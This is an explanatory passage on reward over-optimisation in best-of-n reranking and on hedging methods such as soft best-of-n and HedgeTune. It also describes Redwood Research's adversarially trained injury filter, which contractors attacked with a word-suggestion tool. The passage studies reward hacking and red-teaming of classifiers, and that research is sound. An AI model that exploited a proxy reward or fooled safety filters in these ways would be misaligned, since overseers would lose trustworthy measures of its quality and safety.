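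For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The distance $d$ (unrelated to the probability of noticing) measures how far selection has shifted the outputs from what the generator normally writes. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the eventual loss, so quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

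The distance grows slowly, from 0.80 with 4 candidates to 1.90 with 100 and 3.16 with 60,000. A good proxy can therefore remain useful with many candidates. An entailment classifier, which wasn't trained to predict preference, may reach its peak with far fewer.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this behaviour. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected quality of a text with a given score is:

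$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If noise varies as much as quality, half of any gain in the score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Since the gold score did eventually fall, the noise must have had a different distribution or the proxy must have failed more systematically, as the invented classifier does in its top 5%.

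A newer study looks at how far a developer can push selection with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the possible gain is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the limit on the squared distance $d^2$, $M$ is the number of preference comparisons, and $p$ is the share of the compared outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Selecting harder than the data justifies brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

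Aouad and colleagues tested this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The best achievable gold score grew as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so returns to extra data diminish quickly. A fit to $\log M$ was nearly as good (for the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

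An entailment classifier is not trained on preference comparisons, so $M$ is zero and the bound allows no gain. This is too pessimistic, because entailment labels carry some information about what people like, and the bound only accounts for information from preference comparisons. The bound still gives a reason to expect less from an entailment classifier than from a reward model of the same quality.

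### Finding the point to stop

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking for methods that select among finished outputs. Their definition concerns a setting, such as the number of candidates, that raises both the expected proxy score and the distance from the generator's normal output. Hacking occurs if, beyond some value of that setting, expected true quality is lower than at that value while the proxy score and the distance keep rising. They call that value the hacking threshold, which is four candidates in the invented example. They compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

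Their first theorem states that true quality changes direction at most once as the setting increases. It claims this for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose that the only supported candidates are those in the lower half by score and those between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. The chance that the highest-scoring candidate is supported then falls from 51% with one candidate to 8% with five, climbs to 68% with 200, and drops below 1% with 5,000. The claim does hold for best-of-*n* if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is more plausible. As the number of candidates increases, the quality of the selected output can then rise steadily, rise and fall, fall and rise, or fall steadily.

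The remedy that Khalaf and colleagues propose is to use the score less aggressively, which they call hedging. One way is to choose a smaller $n$. Another is soft best-of-*n*, which picks candidate $i$ at random with a probability that depends on its score $r_i$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and with a very large $\lambda$ the method always picks the highest-scoring one. A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random around a chosen average.

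The HedgeTune algorithm finds the best setting from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true quality scores. For soft best-of-*n*, it finds the $\lambda$ at which true quality and proxy score are no longer correlated among the selected outputs. Beyond that point, selecting more strongly for high proxy scores would lower true quality.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. With about 50 candidates or more, tuned soft best-of-*n* gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. In another test, they trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model and added 25% label noise in some runs. Tuning avoided the decline in true reward when hacking appeared, but the best setting was no selection when the proxy was always at odds with true quality.

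"True quality" was an automatic score in these experiments too. To tune an entailment reranker for human preference, a developer would need people to judge a sample of outputs. These judgments would only have to be collected once, but the sample would have to be large if the effect is only a few points.

### A filter meant to leave preference alone

For some filters, an unchanged win rate is the goal. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes one such filter from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A version of GPT-Neo trained on fan fiction generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of a story. The filter had to block sentences that introduced an injury, almost without exception, while keeping the story as good as before.

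The classifier used the DeBERTa architecture, as many entailment classifiers do, but was trained on passages that people had labelled for injuries. Ziegler and colleagues then trained further versions on three sets of examples meant to fool it. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, the second consisted of automatic paraphrases of the first, and contractors wrote the third using a tool that suggested word changes.

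The researchers made the filter as strict as they could without a noticeable loss of quality. People compared many pairs of unfiltered completions for each prompt, and the researchers estimated the win rate at any threshold by counting how often completions that would have passed the filter had won. This let them reuse the same judgments for every classifier and threshold. They chose the strictest threshold that kept the lower end of the win rate's 95% confidence interval above 48%. At that threshold, the filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury.

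In a direct test, people compared filtered and unfiltered completions for 5,000 prompts. If 100 sampled completions in a row failed the filter, that comparison counted as a loss for the filter.

| Training of the classifier | Injuries per 100,000 filtered completions (estimate) | Harmless completions rejected | Win rate against unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 3.0 | 25.5% | 49.3% ± 0.7 |
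| Plus hand-written attacks | 4.9 | 27.0% | 49.6% ± 0.7 |
| Plus paraphrases | 3.4 | 27.8% | 49.2% ± 0.7 |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2.2 | 24.5% | 49.4% ± 0.7 |

Without a filter, about 2,400 in 100,000 completions contained an injury. The differences between the four classifiers in the first column mean little, because each missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test set.

Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the filter did not significantly reduce quality, which is nearly right. All four win rates are below 50%, and the interval for the third classifier, 48.5% to 49.9%, just excludes 50%. A loss of about half a percentage point is likely, but a loss of more than two points is very unlikely. This is much stronger evidence than a small experiment that finds no difference, because the researchers decided in advance how large a loss they would accept and collected enough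 comparisons to rule out a larger one.

A gain was unlikely because only 2.4% of the unfiltered completions contained an injury. Even if readers had disliked every injury and the filter had made nothing else worse, the win rate would have reached only 51.2%. Many readers probably don't mind injuries in fan fiction.

With the last classifier's error rates, the filter formula predicts 2.7 injuries per 100,000, close to the estimated 2.2. But it predicts only 1.4 draws per completion, while the classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of the completions proposed during resampling, which implies 2 to 2.5 draws. The draw counts differ because prompts vary. Nearly every completion passes after a quiet scene, but the program may need dozens of draws in the middle of a fight.

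Contractors could still defeat the filter by deliberately searching for failures. With the word-suggestion tool, they took 26 minutes on average to find an injury that the last classifier accepted, twice as long as with the first classifier.

The filter could reject a quarter of harmless completions without lowering quality because a story can continue in many equally good ways. A cited answer has fewer good alternatives, since there may be only one correct fact to report and a few good ways to word it. Ziegler and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to other kinds of text.
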